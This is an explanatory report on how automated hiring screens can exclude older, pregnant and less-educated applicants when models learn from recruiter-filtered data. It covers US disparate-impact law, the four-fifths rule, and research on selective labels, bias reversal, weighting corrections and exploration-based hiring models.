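# Automated hiring screens and the exclusion of older, pregnant and less-educated applicants after human filtering

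## How applicants are screened and which exclusions are unlawful

Employers that receive more applications than their staff can read often use software to sort them. This report uses "screening tool" to mean software that scores, ranks, recommends or rejects applicants before anyone makes a final hiring decision. Some tools apply a rule that a manager entered. Others learn from records of earlier applicants. Recruiters had usually sorted those applicants already, so the software learns partly from the recruiters' rejections. Whether a tool penalises older, pregnant or less-educated applicants depends on the kind of tool, the data behind it and when the recruiters did their sorting.

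Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that many US workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The article warns that without guardrails, these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

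### The path of one application

A hypothetical applicant is 52, has no degree and wants a job handling claims at an insurance company. The hiring process starts with sourcing, before she applies. The company advertises the post, and its recruiters search databases of profiles for people to invite. An advertising system selects who sees the post, and a search engine ranks the profiles. If the advertisement never reaches her, the company will have no record of her.

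Suppose a woman sees a job advertisement and applies. Her résumé goes into an applicant tracking system, the company's database of applications, and screening begins. Software extracts her job titles, dates and qualifications. The form may ask whether she has a bachelor's degree, and a "no" may end her application within seconds. Otherwise, a tool may give her a score of, say, 61 out of 100 and rank her 140th among 400 applicants. A recruiter who opens only the top 50 files will never read hers, so a ranking can exclude people without formally rejecting them.

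People do more of the work at the interview stage, although some employers also use software to score tests or recorded answers. At the selection stage, a manager chooses among the finalists and can sometimes still see their earlier scores. Recruiters call the whole sequence the hiring funnel because each stage lets through fewer people than the one before, with most applicants leaving at screening.

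### Fixed rules, trained models and language models

A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote, such as a minimum level of education or an age limit. The computer applies it to every applicant in the same way, and anyone with access to the settings can read it. Past applicants have no influence on it. If the rule excludes a group, it does so because of the condition that person chose.

To train a model on past applicants, developers collect old applications and the recorded result of each. A learning program adjusts numerical weights until the model's predictions match those results as closely as possible. The employer then applies the same weights to new applications. Nobody writes the resulting rule, so it may penalize applicants for gaps in employment without anyone having intended that.

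The newest kind is a general language model, the type of system behind chatbots, trained on very large amounts of text. An employer or vendor gives it the job description, the résumé and an instruction, such as to rate the candidate's fit from 1 to 10. This requires no data on the employer's past applicants, so the employer's recruiters don't influence the scores unless the vendor includes examples of their decisions in the instruction or trains the model further on them. Otherwise, any link the model makes between a graduation date and suitability for a job comes from its general training.

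One product can use a degree rule to remove some applicants, a trained model to rank the rest, and a language model to summarise the top 50 for the recruiter. Someone investigating a rejection therefore has to find out which component produced it.

### Features, training labels and proxies

A model's features are the pieces of information it uses about an applicant, such as years of experience, last job title and qualifications. The training label is the recorded result that developers train it to predict. A toy model for the claims job might award two points for each year of claims work, add ten for a degree and subtract five for a gap of more than a year. The applicant above, with twelve years' experience, no degree and one gap, scores 24 − 5 = 19. A rival with five years' experience, a degree and no gap scores 10 + 10 = 20 and ranks above her. Without the gap penalty, she would have scored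 24 and ranked above the rival.

The source of such a penalty depends largely on the label, the outcome the model is trained to predict. "Recruiter advanced this person" is easy to obtain because employers can have it for every past applicant, but it records recruiters' judgments. If recruiters tended to pass over people with employment gaps, a model that predicts their decisions well will mark those people down too. "Performed well in the job" is closer to what the employer wants to know, but it exists only for people who were hired.

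A proxy is a feature that reveals a characteristic without stating it. Graduation year, for example, reveals most people's age to within a few years, even if the date of birth is deleted from the form. A gap in employment can point to pregnancy or childcare, but much less reliably, because illness, study and unemployment leave the same gap. Some proxies also carry information that an employer may fairly want. Years of experience rise with age but may also bear on how well someone handles claims, so removing every feature that tracks age would remove some useful ones. Education rarely needs a proxy because applicants usually state their qualifications, and an employer can filter on them directly.

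### Where the human screen stands

In a prior human screen, recruiters reject some applicants before the data reaches the tool. This screen can occur in either of two places.

Applicants may be excluded before anyone records the training data. Suppose an insurer once had 1,000 applicants, of whom recruiters interviewed 200 and managers hired 50. A developer who wants to predict job performance has ratings for only those 50. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the outcome is known only for people whom an earlier decision-maker let through. The developer could instead use the recruiters' decisions as labels for all 1,000 applicants, but those labels would show only whom the recruiters chose to interview.

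Recruiters or staffing agencies can also remove some current applicants before a hiring tool scores the rest. Suppose 100 people under 40 and 100 people aged 40 or over apply, and recruiters forward 60 of the younger group and 30 of the older group to the tool. The tool then advances half of each, 30 and 15. A check of only the applicants the tool scored will show identical rates of 50 percent, but the rates among all who applied are 30 percent for the younger group and 15 percent for the older. This kind of screening changes which applicants the model scores but leaves its weights unchanged. An employer may well have human screening both at this stage and in the data used to train the tool.

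### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law recognizes two theories, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. A coded rule that rejects everyone over 55 does this, as does a recruiter who discards a résumé on learning that the applicant is pregnant. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification. A trained model has no motives, so complaints about one will often fit disparate impact more easily.

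Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, sets out the steps in a disparate-impact case. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the plaintiff must show that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Burrows's test for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

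The three groups stand differently in this scheme.

- **Age.** Federal law protects people from the age of 40, and only against preference for the young: under the regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), an employer may favour an older person over a younger one, even when the younger is also over 40. How far job applicants can use the disparate-impact theory for age is a disputed point that returns with the lawsuit against Workday.
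- **Pregnancy.** It counts as part of sex, because the Pregnancy Discrimination Act amended Title VII to make discrimination over pregnancy and related conditions unlawful, as the law firm behind Constangy's *The Big Ten* notes.
- **Education.** Federal law does not protect it in itself, though a degree requirement can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a group that the law does protect, as the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971).

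### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The usual first measure of disparate impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply to the insurer, and its screening tool advances 120 men and 66 women. The men's rate is 30 percent and the women's is 22 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 22 ÷ 30, or about 0.73.

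The insurer's tool has a selection-rate ratio of 0.73, below the 0.8 benchmark that federal agencies use. The benchmark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice adopted jointly in 1978. The guidelines, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), say that the agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disproportionate exclusion.

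The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow for departures in both directions. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool advances five men and three women, the ratio is 0.6, but one more woman would have raised it to 0.8. The agencies may disregard a gap that rests on such small numbers and is not statistically significant. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 50 and 45 percent, the ratio is 0.9, but chance would almost never produce a difference that large. A gap this small can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

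The result also depends on which stage of hiring is measured. Suppose the insurer hires 12 of the 120 men and 9 of the 66 women who passed the screen. Each sex then has an overall hiring rate of 3 percent, so the total does not show the disparity at the screening stage. The agencies say they will not usually pursue a single component when the whole process shows no adverse impact. This is a policy on enforcement discretion, and the tool has still rejected women at a higher rate than men. The Labor Department's copy of the text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), does not count recruitment practices as selection procedures, so the measure excludes sourcing.

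An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can defend it by validation, which means producing evidence that the procedure is related to the job. One accepted form of evidence is a study showing that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of job performance. Showing that a trained model reproduces recruiters' past choices very accurately does not meet that standard, because agreement with recruiters is not job performance. The strength of evidence needed also depends on how the employer uses the scores, and evidence that supports a pass mark may be too weak to support ranking applicants.

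The four-fifths rule has never covered age. The guidelines apply it to race, sex and ethnic groups, and expressly exclude employers' duties under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Dividing the selection rate of applicants over 40 by that of younger applicants may still be informative, but the 0.8 benchmark has no official standing for age.

The guidelines cover pregnancy only as part of sex, so a comparison of men with women can easily miss the exclusion of pregnant applicants. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 300 female applicants are pregnant and the tool rejects all of them, but advances 84 of the other 280 women, the same 30 percent as the men. The overall rate for women is 28 percent and the impact ratio is 0.93. The guidelines call for records by sex, race and ethnic group, which would not reveal this pattern.

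### The current status of the guidelines

The federal government is now dismantling the guidelines. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded at the request of the EEOC's chair that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the rules for federal civil service hiring, cited that opinion when it removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, but it kept the requirement that federal hiring procedures be job-related. The change took effect on July 31, according to the law firm NT Lakis, which expects limited practical impact on private employers.

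The EEOC's own version matters more for private employers. In July 2026 the agency published plans to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts from January 2027. A separate proposal to end the record-keeping duties must first go through public comment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. Such timetables often slip, and even if this one holds, the 1978 text stays in force until January 2027.

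Disparate impact liability would survive rescission because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring claims, and employers would still have to justify a procedure that disproportionately excludes a protected group. But employers would lose the agreed method for proving that justification, as National Law Review points out, and it is an open question whether courts will keep using the old validation principles anyway.

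The Justice Department's opinion goes further than the planned rescission. It proposes to treat selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", which would make disparate-impact claims much harder to win. In a reply summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell, a group of former agency leaders argue that the Supreme Court has for years found that the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact can be enforced side by side. They also argue that the department's opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

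## How earlier human rejections change what a model learns

An employer that has to defend a trained model, under the 1978 guidelines or their replacement, needs to know what the model learned. That depends partly on which applicants recruiters had already rejected. In a mathematical analysis, *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) found that whether a model trained on biased decisions repeats the bias, as many people assume it will, depends on the training label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. If the label is the recruiters' decisions, the model's scores for a group fall as the recruiters become more biased against that group, which is bias inheritance. If the label is the job performance of the people the recruiters let through, the group's scores rise as that bias grows, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

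### From police searches to hiring

Rambachan and Roth explain their theory through police searches. Officers search people they suspect of carrying contraband, and biased officers need less suspicion to search an African American. A data scientist later learns who was carrying contraband, but only among the people searched. In the hiring version, a biased manager demands more of African American applicants before hiring them. The algebra is the same for any group, so it also applies if the insurer's recruiters are biased against older applicants.

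Each applicant has recorded features, X, such as job titles, qualifications and years of experience. The recruiter also notices unrecorded features, U, such as how clearly the applicant explained a difficult claim on the telephone. R is 1 for older applicants and 0 for younger ones. Y is 1 if the applicant would succeed in the job and 0 otherwise.

The recruiter combines X, U and R into an estimate of the applicant's chance of success and lets the person through if

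E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR.

The left side is the estimate, c is the ordinary bar, and τ is the extra margin the recruiter demands of older people. With c at 50 percent and τ at 20 points, the recruiter accepts a younger applicant with a 55 percent chance and rejects an older one with a 65 percent chance. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The recruiter estimates accurately but acts as though hiring an older person had an extra drawback.

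Y becomes known only for the people who get through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates this problem with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. The developer then trains a hiring model on X and R without U, even though U helped determine who is in the data.

### Three training labels for the same applicants

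Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people apply, with files that look alike apart from age. In each group, 500 applicants are strong, with an 80 percent chance of succeeding in the job, and 500 are weak, with a 40 percent chance. So 600 people in each group would succeed. Recruiters can tell strong applicants from weak ones in conversation, but the files don't show the difference. They take all 500 strong younger people and 250 of the weak ones. From the older group, they take only 250 strong people.

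Of the 750 younger people they took, 500 succeed (400 strong and 100 weak), or 67 percent. Of the 250 older people, 200 succeed, or 80 percent. A model trained on these outcomes will score older applicants 13 percentage points higher, although the two groups are equally good.

A developer who uses the recruiters' decisions as the label gets the opposite result from the same applicants. Recruiters accepted 75 percent of the younger group and 25 percent of the older group, and the model will predict those rates. The developer might instead keep success as the label and count every rejected person, whose outcome is unknown, as a failure. The younger group then has 500 successes in 1,000 and the older group has 200 in 1,000.

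| Training label | Training sample | Younger | Older | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the job | People the recruiters took | 67% | 80% | Bias reversal |
| The recruiters' decision | All applicants | 75% | 25% | Bias inheritance |
| Success, with rejected people counted as failures | All applicants | 50% | 20% | Bias inheritance |
| True success rate, for comparison | All applicants | 60% | 60% | |

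The proof of bias reversal starts with people of the same age who have the same file. Their average success rate is μ, and U* is the number of points by which the recruiter's private information puts one person above or below that average. In the example, μ is 60, and U* is +20 for a strong applicant and −20 for a weak one. Because recruiters select on U*, the success rate among the people they select is μ plus those people's average U*. A stricter threshold removes people with the lowest U* first, so the average U* of those who remain can only rise or stay level. In the example, the success rate among those selected is 60 + 7 for the younger group and 60 + 20 for the older group.

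Rambachan and Roth's theorem describes how the scores change as bias grows. If the recruiters had treated older and younger applicants the same, both groups would score 67. Refusing the 250 weak older applicants raises the older group's score to 80. Refusing half of the strong ones as well leaves it at 80, because the people refused are no worse than those who remain. The younger group's score stays at 67 throughout because the recruiters' standard for that group doesn't change.

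A model can inherit human bias when that bias changes the labels it learns from. A model trained on human decisions predicts the share of older applicants who clear the bar, and that share can only fall as humans raise the bar for them. If the developer counts rejected people as failures, each extra rejection can record someone who would have succeeded as a failure. If the developer trains only on known outcomes, bias changes who is in the sample, but each person's label is still correct.

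Rambachan and Roth cite several papers reporting that developers of hiring algorithms commonly use the human decision as the label, and a model trained on that label inherits the bias in those decisions. Nobody can work out the likely direction of the effect for a vendor's tool, including Workday's, without knowing its label and training sample.

Rambachan and Roth also checked their theorems on records of more than 350,000 searches from New York City's stop-question-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officer's stated reason for a stop as the unrecorded information. To imitate officers with more or less bias, they discarded some of the searches using different thresholds for each race. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, the model trained on whether searches found contraband placed fewer of them in the riskier half of the population, while models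 trained on the other two labels placed more of them there. Because the bias was simulated, the exercise confirms that the theorems hold with realistic features but does not measure how biased any recruiters are. It also concerns race rather than age, pregnancy or education.

### What an inflated score does

A model that shows bias reversal is still inaccurate. In the example, it overstates the success rate of all older applicants by 20 points and that of younger applicants by 7. Rambachan and Roth likewise note that as the recruiter's bias grows, the statistical error for the disfavoured group also grows, but in that group's favour.

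How much the error matters depends on whether recruiters still screen applicants before the model does. If the insurer replaces its recruiters with the model, the model will score everyone who applies, including the weak applicants the recruiters used to reject, and its predictions will be too high. If the same recruiters keep screening applicants first, 80 percent of the older applicants who reach the model will succeed, so its score is right for them. But the recruiters will already have rejected three-quarters of the older applicants, including 400 of the 600 who would have succeeded, and high scores for the remaining 250 do not help those they rejected.

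The model that favours the disadvantaged group is not always the more profitable one for an employer. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares a firm's profits when it screens disadvantaged applicants with a model trained on outcomes and with one trained on a prejudiced person's decisions. The two are equally profitable at a single level of past prejudice. The outcome-trained model is more profitable below that level, and the decision-trained model is more profitable above it. This is probably because, after severe prejudice, the outcome-trained model's inflated scores lead it to accept too many unqualified applicants. A firm that acquires data from very prejudiced recruiters may therefore make more money by repeating their prejudice.

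### What the reversal depends on

Bias reversal can occur only if recruiters act on information that the files lack. If the files recorded who was strong, the model would give strong older and strong younger people the same score, because 80 percent of each group succeeded.

It also requires recruiters to judge both groups about equally well. Suppose they cannot tell strong older applicants from weak ones, perhaps because they spend less time on them, and so pick 250 at random. About 125 will be strong and 125 weak, and 150 will succeed. The model then scores older people at 60 percent and younger people at 67 percent, so the older group ranks lower even though the label is job success. Rambachan and Roth prove that their result holds under some kinds of random error in the decision-maker's judgment, but they warn that stereotypes, or judgments that are noisier for one group, may lead to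 different conclusions.

Cowgill (2020) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that inconsistent recruiters can also be useful, because they let through some people they would usually reject, and a model can learn from those people's outcomes. On this theory, a model can remove past bias only if the past decisions were inconsistent enough. Otherwise it will codify the bias or make it worse.

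The weakest assumption is that the employer measures success fairly. Suppose supervisors fail to credit one in three of the older employees' successes. Recorded successes among the 250 older employees fall from 200 to about 133, and the group's success rate drops from 80 percent to 53 percent. That is 13 points below the younger group's 67 percent, so the reversal disappears. If supervisors failed to credit only one in six, the two groups' rates would be equal.

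Some evidence suggests that ratings work against older employees. IÉSEG's *Adapting employee appraisals to avoid age discrimination* describes a field study in a large company, where managers with negative stereotypes about older workers tended to rate those workers' potential lower. The low ratings reduced the workers' chances of promotion the following year. Ratings of potential are more speculative than ratings of work already done. In *Supervisor-Subordinate Age Dissimilarity and Its Impact on Supervisory Ratings of Employability*, all five of the supervisors' ratings fell with employees' age. But the older employees also had less education and longer tenure, so the correlation alone cannot show that the ratings were unfair.

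An ordinary accuracy check will miss this problem, because a model that predicts 53 percent for older people matches the recorded 53 percent. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a company that trains a model on skewed performance reviews. The model can appear to pass a fairness test because the test uses the same reviews.

### When recruiters took nobody from a group

If the recruiters had hired no older people, the developer would have no data on how they performed, but the software would still score a 58-year-old. It might give age no weight and score her like a younger person with the same file, or it might take a trend found among people aged 25 to 39 and extend it to 58. Either way, the score would reflect the software's design rather than evidence of how older people perform.

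A fixed degree rule can create the same gap for less-educated applicants. If the rule rejected everyone without a degree, a model trained on the applicants who passed has no examples of people without degrees. Dropping the rule later does not add those examples to the training data.

Retraining can make the gap harder to notice. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, using a population of two types. In hiring terms, every applicant would succeed, but nine in ten belong to a type that the current model rejects. The employer sees outcomes only for the accepted tenth, all of whom succeed. When the model is retrained on those outcomes, it gives belonging to the accepted type the largest weight allowed, although training on all applicants would have set that weight to zero. A single round of retraining produces the largest possible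 error, even though the applicants have not changed.

### Withholding age while proxies remain

If the developer deletes age from the data and nothing else in the files differs between the groups, the model has to give everyone the same score. A model trained on outcomes predicts a 70 percent chance of success for everyone, because 700 of the 1,000 people the recruiters accepted succeeded. If it is trained on the recruiters' decisions instead, it predicts a 50 percent chance of being accepted for everyone.

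Real files contain proxies for traits such as age. Suppose 90 percent of the older applicants and 10 percent of the younger ones list a discontinued software package, and that listing it is unrelated to whether an applicant is strong or weak. Recruiters took 300 of the 1,000 people who list the package and 700 of the 1,000 who do not. A model trained on those decisions scores people who list the package at 30 percent and everyone else at 70 percent, so most older applicants are still penalized, as are the 100 younger people who list it. A model trained on outcomes scores the same two groups at 77 and 67 percent, which keeps most of the reversal.

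If the remaining features reveal age perfectly, Rambachan and Roth's results hold exactly as if age were still in the data. If they reveal it only partly, the effect of extra bias against older people can fall on younger people. For example, if the older people shut out by that bias are mostly those who do not list the old package, their absence changes the score for files without it, and most of those files belong to younger people. Pregnancy will usually be only partly revealed, since an employment gap is a weak sign of it, and the theorems do not establish a general result for weak signs.

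Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much a biased label can do through proxies. Their study concerns gender and university admissions. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth, and then raised men's scores and lowered women's by a chosen average amount, b. They trained a model on text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a document, and left gender out. In simplified form, their result for the advantage that the model gives to a male version of an application over a female version is

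advantage = baseline + 2b × (how strongly the text reveals gender).

The last term was 0.91, where 1 means complete disclosure. The baseline was −0.67, which gave women a slight advantage even with unaltered scores. With b at 1 point, the model would favour the male version by about 1.2 points. With b at 2.5, almost no women remained among the top fifth of applicants.

Isley and colleagues then replaced names, pronouns and other gendered words with neutral ones. A model could still tell men from women. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, it identified which was which about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Discarding the embeddings and scoring each application on 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses, worked better. Models trained on those measures showed almost no gender gap, even when the labels were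 heavily biased. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that biased labels can still lower the weight on a legitimate measure that one group satisfies more often. In hiring, a model trained on labels biased against older people could similarly undervalue long experience, even without using any disguised sign of age.

Removing the protected characteristic from a model's data can also prevent the model from correcting for biased human judgments. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of teachers whose recommendation letters understate the ability of one racial group. Only a model with access to race can detect that students from that group do better at college than other students with similar letters, and adjust for it. The same reasoning would apply to interview notes that understate older applicants' ability, provided that the later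 outcomes were fair. The law may not permit such an adjustment.

### Weighting the people who got through

A standard correction for selective labels is inverse propensity weighting. The developer estimates each person's chance of selection and gives more weight to people who were selected despite a low chance, so that they represent similar people who were not. Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues, who work on hiring at Amazon, define the weight in *Inverse Propensity Weighting for evaluating employee assessments* as the overall hiring rate divided by the person's chance of being hired.

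The method works for the younger group if the files record who is strong. Recruiters took every strong younger person and half of the weak ones, so each weak person they took counts double. The 250 weak people now represent 500, and the weighted successes are 400 + 200, which gives the correct rate of 60 percent.

Weighting fails if strength is unrecorded. Every younger applicant then appears to have had the same 75 percent chance of selection, so everyone gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 67 percent. The older group's estimate stays at 80 percent, and recording strength would not correct it, because recruiters took no weak older people and so no one in the data can be weighted to represent them. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, state both conditions formally. Every kind of person must have had some chance of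 selection, and the developer must adjust for everything that influenced both the selection and the outcome. They call adjusting for unrecorded information infeasible.

Bakhos and colleagues report good results in simulations. In the simulated data where a naive analysis went wrong most easily, it overstated the correlation between assessment scores and job performance by about 0.13 with 10,000 candidates, while a refined version of the weighting came within 0.01. But the simulation supplied each candidate's true chance of being hired, with some random noise added. A real employer has to estimate that chance from recorded features, and the estimate will be systematically wrong if recruiters relied on unrecorded impressions. Very small chances also cause problems, because a person who had a 1 percent chance counts a hundred times as much as one who was certain to be hired, and a few such people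 can dominate the result.

Differences between recruiters can partly make up for the missing records of rejected applicants' performance. If applications are assigned to recruiters at random, strict and lenient recruiters see similar applicants, so the lenient recruiters' records show how people whom a strict recruiter would reject perform. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) applies this idea to bail decisions in New York City, extrapolating from the most lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. A conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same underlying risk of misconduct. The corrected model removed that gap and reduced mean squared error by 12.1 percent.

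Hiring is a harder case. Judges release most defendants, but the insurer described earlier hired only 50 people out of 1,000, so the extrapolation would have to go much further. If every recruiter avoids older applicants, comparing lenient and strict recruiters also reveals little about those applicants.

Without such variation, a developer can still calculate the range of success rates consistent with the data. In the example, 200 older people are known to have succeeded and 750 have no recorded outcome, so the older group's success rate is between 20 and 95 percent. The younger group's is between 50 and 75 percent. Counting rejected people as failures assumes the lowest rate in each range. Valdrighi and colleagues propose training against the worst case within such ranges, and prove that the resulting model stays within a limited distance of the one that complete data would give. The guarantee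 weakens as the ranges widen, and they are widest for the groups that recruiters rejected most. An employer can narrow the ranges by deliberately letting through some applicants about whom the model is uncertain.

### Fairness corrections fitted to screened people

A developer might leave the sample unchanged and correct the model's results instead. One common correction aims for equal opportunity, meaning that the same share of each group passes among people who would succeed. The developer adjusts a separate pass mark for each group until these shares match. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) show that the shares may match within the sample but still differ among all applicants. They call the remaining gap residual unfairness.

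If the files on the 2,000 applicants did record strength, a model that passed only strong people would treat younger and older applicants alike, passing 400 of the 600 in each group who would succeed. But the developer could check the model only on people the recruiters took. Among those, it would pass 400 of the 500 younger people who succeeded, or 80 percent, and all 200 of the older people who succeeded, so it would appear to favour older people.

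To equalise the rates, the developer makes the older group's test stricter, so that 80 percent of strong people in each group pass in the training data. Among all applicants, the model still passes 400 of the 600 younger people who would succeed, or 67 percent, but only 320 of the 600 older ones, or 53 percent. The correction created this gap. Relaxing the younger group's test instead would also disadvantage older people.

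Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt." Recruiters gave weak younger applicants a chance but gave weak older applicants none, so the older people who succeeded in the data were all strong applicants. Kallus and Zhou found a similar pattern in New York's stop-and-frisk records. They adjusted a model so that, among people the police had stopped, it would target 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that across the city's whole population, the rate would be 11 percent for white people, 14 percent for Black people and 20 percent for white Hispanic people.

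Weighting can repair the correction if the developer has files for all applicants. Employers that keep rejected applications can do this more easily than the police, who have no records of the people they never stopped. But it again works only if recruiters based their decisions on what is in the files and accepted at least some applicants of every kind.

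## Two employers whose algorithms learned from screened applicants

Two studies used real hiring data to examine what happens when a model learns from applicants whom recruiters have already screened. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used old applications to a large US company to work out whom different algorithms would have interviewed. In Cowgill's experiment, an algorithm gave some software engineers an interview regardless of what the company's screeners thought of them. In both studies, the algorithms' picks were more likely to pass interviews than the recruiters'. In *Hiring as Exploration*, a standard model would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, whereas Cowgill reports that his algorithm helped candidates with unconventional backgrounds, including racial minorities.

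### The Fortune 500 company and its data

Li and colleagues studied a Fortune 500 company that was hiring for jobs in data science, finance and business analysis. The study covers 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 and leaves out campus recruiting, where recruiters meet students in person. For the other jobs, recruiters decided whom to interview by reading standardised information in the hiring software, without meeting the applicants. They rejected about 95 percent of applicants, and about one in ten of those interviewed took a job at the company.

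In 2016 and 2017, the training period, 48,719 people applied and recruiters interviewed 2,617 of them. Only the interviewees entered the training data, labeled by whether they received and accepted an offer. Li and colleagues chose not to predict recruiters' decisions or to count rejected applicants as failures, because either label would treat a recruiter's decision as a measure of the applicant's quality.

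They then applied their models to the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. Each month, an algorithm could pick as many people as the recruiters had interviewed. The algorithms never made an actual hiring decision.

Many firms train a model once and keep using it unchanged. Li and colleagues describe this fixed model, but the published paper gives no results for it. It compares two other designs with the recruiters:

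- **The updated supervised model** starts from the 2016–2017 data and ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. "Supervised" means that it learns from examples whose outcomes are known. After every 100 applicants, Li and colleagues added the outcomes of the people it had selected and retrained it.
- **The bonus model** starts with the same predictions and also retrains after every 100 applicants, but it adds points for applicants about whom the data are uncertain.

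The starting predictions were only moderately accurate. Given one interviewee who was hired and one who was not, the model ranked the hired person higher 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### The uncertainty bonus

If recruiters have interviewed few people with an unusual background, a model's estimate for such people rests on little evidence. When the estimate is low, a supervised model doesn't select them, so the company never finds out whether the estimate was wrong. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. A gambler who plays only the machine that has paid best so far will not learn whether another pays better.

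The bonus model addresses this by ranking people on an optimistic estimate:

score = Ê[Y | X] + αB(X), where B(X) = √((X − X̄)′ V⁻¹ (X − X̄)).

Ê[Y | X] is the predicted chance that an applicant with features X would be hired if interviewed. B(X) measures how far those features are from the average, X̄. V measures how much each feature varies in the training data, so that an unusual value counts for more when the feature rarely varies. The weight α is 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95 percent confidence interval.

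As a made-up example with a single feature, suppose that 100 of 2,500 past interviewees had attended a community college, a two-year local college. The average X̄ is then 0.04, and V is 2,500 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 96. Applicant A, who did not attend one, has a predicted chance of 20 percent, while Applicant B, who did, has a predicted chance of 12 percent.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
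| Predicted chance of being hired | 20% | 12% |
| Distance from average, B(X) | 0.04 ÷ √96 = 0.004 | 0.96 ÷ √96 = 0.098 |
| Bonus, 1.96 × B(X) | 0.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Final score | 20.8 | 31.2 |

The supervised model would select A for an interview, and the bonus model would select B. If the company then interviewed 900 more people like B and the predictions did not change, B's bonus would fall to about 5 points and A would be ahead again. If those 900 did well, B's predicted chance would rise, and B would no longer need the bonus to be selected.

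Li and colleagues included race, ethnicity and gender among the features, but the formula does not refer to diversity, and an applicant can also earn a bonus for an unusual degree or career.

### Whom each method would have interviewed

| | All applicants | Human recruiters | Updated supervised model | Bonus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, of those selected | – | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |
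| Black or Hispanic | 13% | 9% | 4% | 24% |
| Asian | 58% | 57% | 56% | 43% |
| White | 29% | 34% | 40% | 33% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |

The supervised model raised the share of women among the applicants it selected but cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants. Its effect on one group is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another, which is a reason not to apply these results to older or pregnant applicants. When Li and colleagues changed the label to receiving an offer, whether or not the person accepted, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants fell below 2 percent under the supervised model, compared with about 15 percent under the bonus model.

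A model trained on outcomes can favour groups that recruiters held to a higher standard. This bias reversal depends on recruiters acting on information missing from the files, and these recruiters had little information that the model lacked. Li and colleagues could check this because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random. Strict screeners did not end up with better interviewees than lenient ones, though they should have if screeners were spotting hidden strengths.

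The outcome a model is trained to predict also matters. Black and Hispanic people made up about 9 percent of interviewees but less than 5 percent of hires, which suggests that interviews led to jobs for them at roughly half the rate they did for others. A model trained to predict hiring will learn that pattern. It is impossible to tell from the data whether these candidates performed worse or interviewers underrated them, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' biases may affect who is hired.

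They also tried removing race, ethnicity and gender from the bonus model. The Black and Hispanic share among those selected fell from 24 to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' 9 percent, while the Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent. Asian applicants had earned small bonuses because their race was very common in the data. Once race was removed, their less common education and work histories made them look more distinctive.

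A quota worked less well. When Li and colleagues made the supervised model select groups in proportion to their share of applicants, its estimated hiring rate dropped to about 10 percent, no better than the recruiters'. They attribute the drop to applications arriving continuously, which meant the model had to meet the quota in every batch of 100, however strong or weak that batch was.

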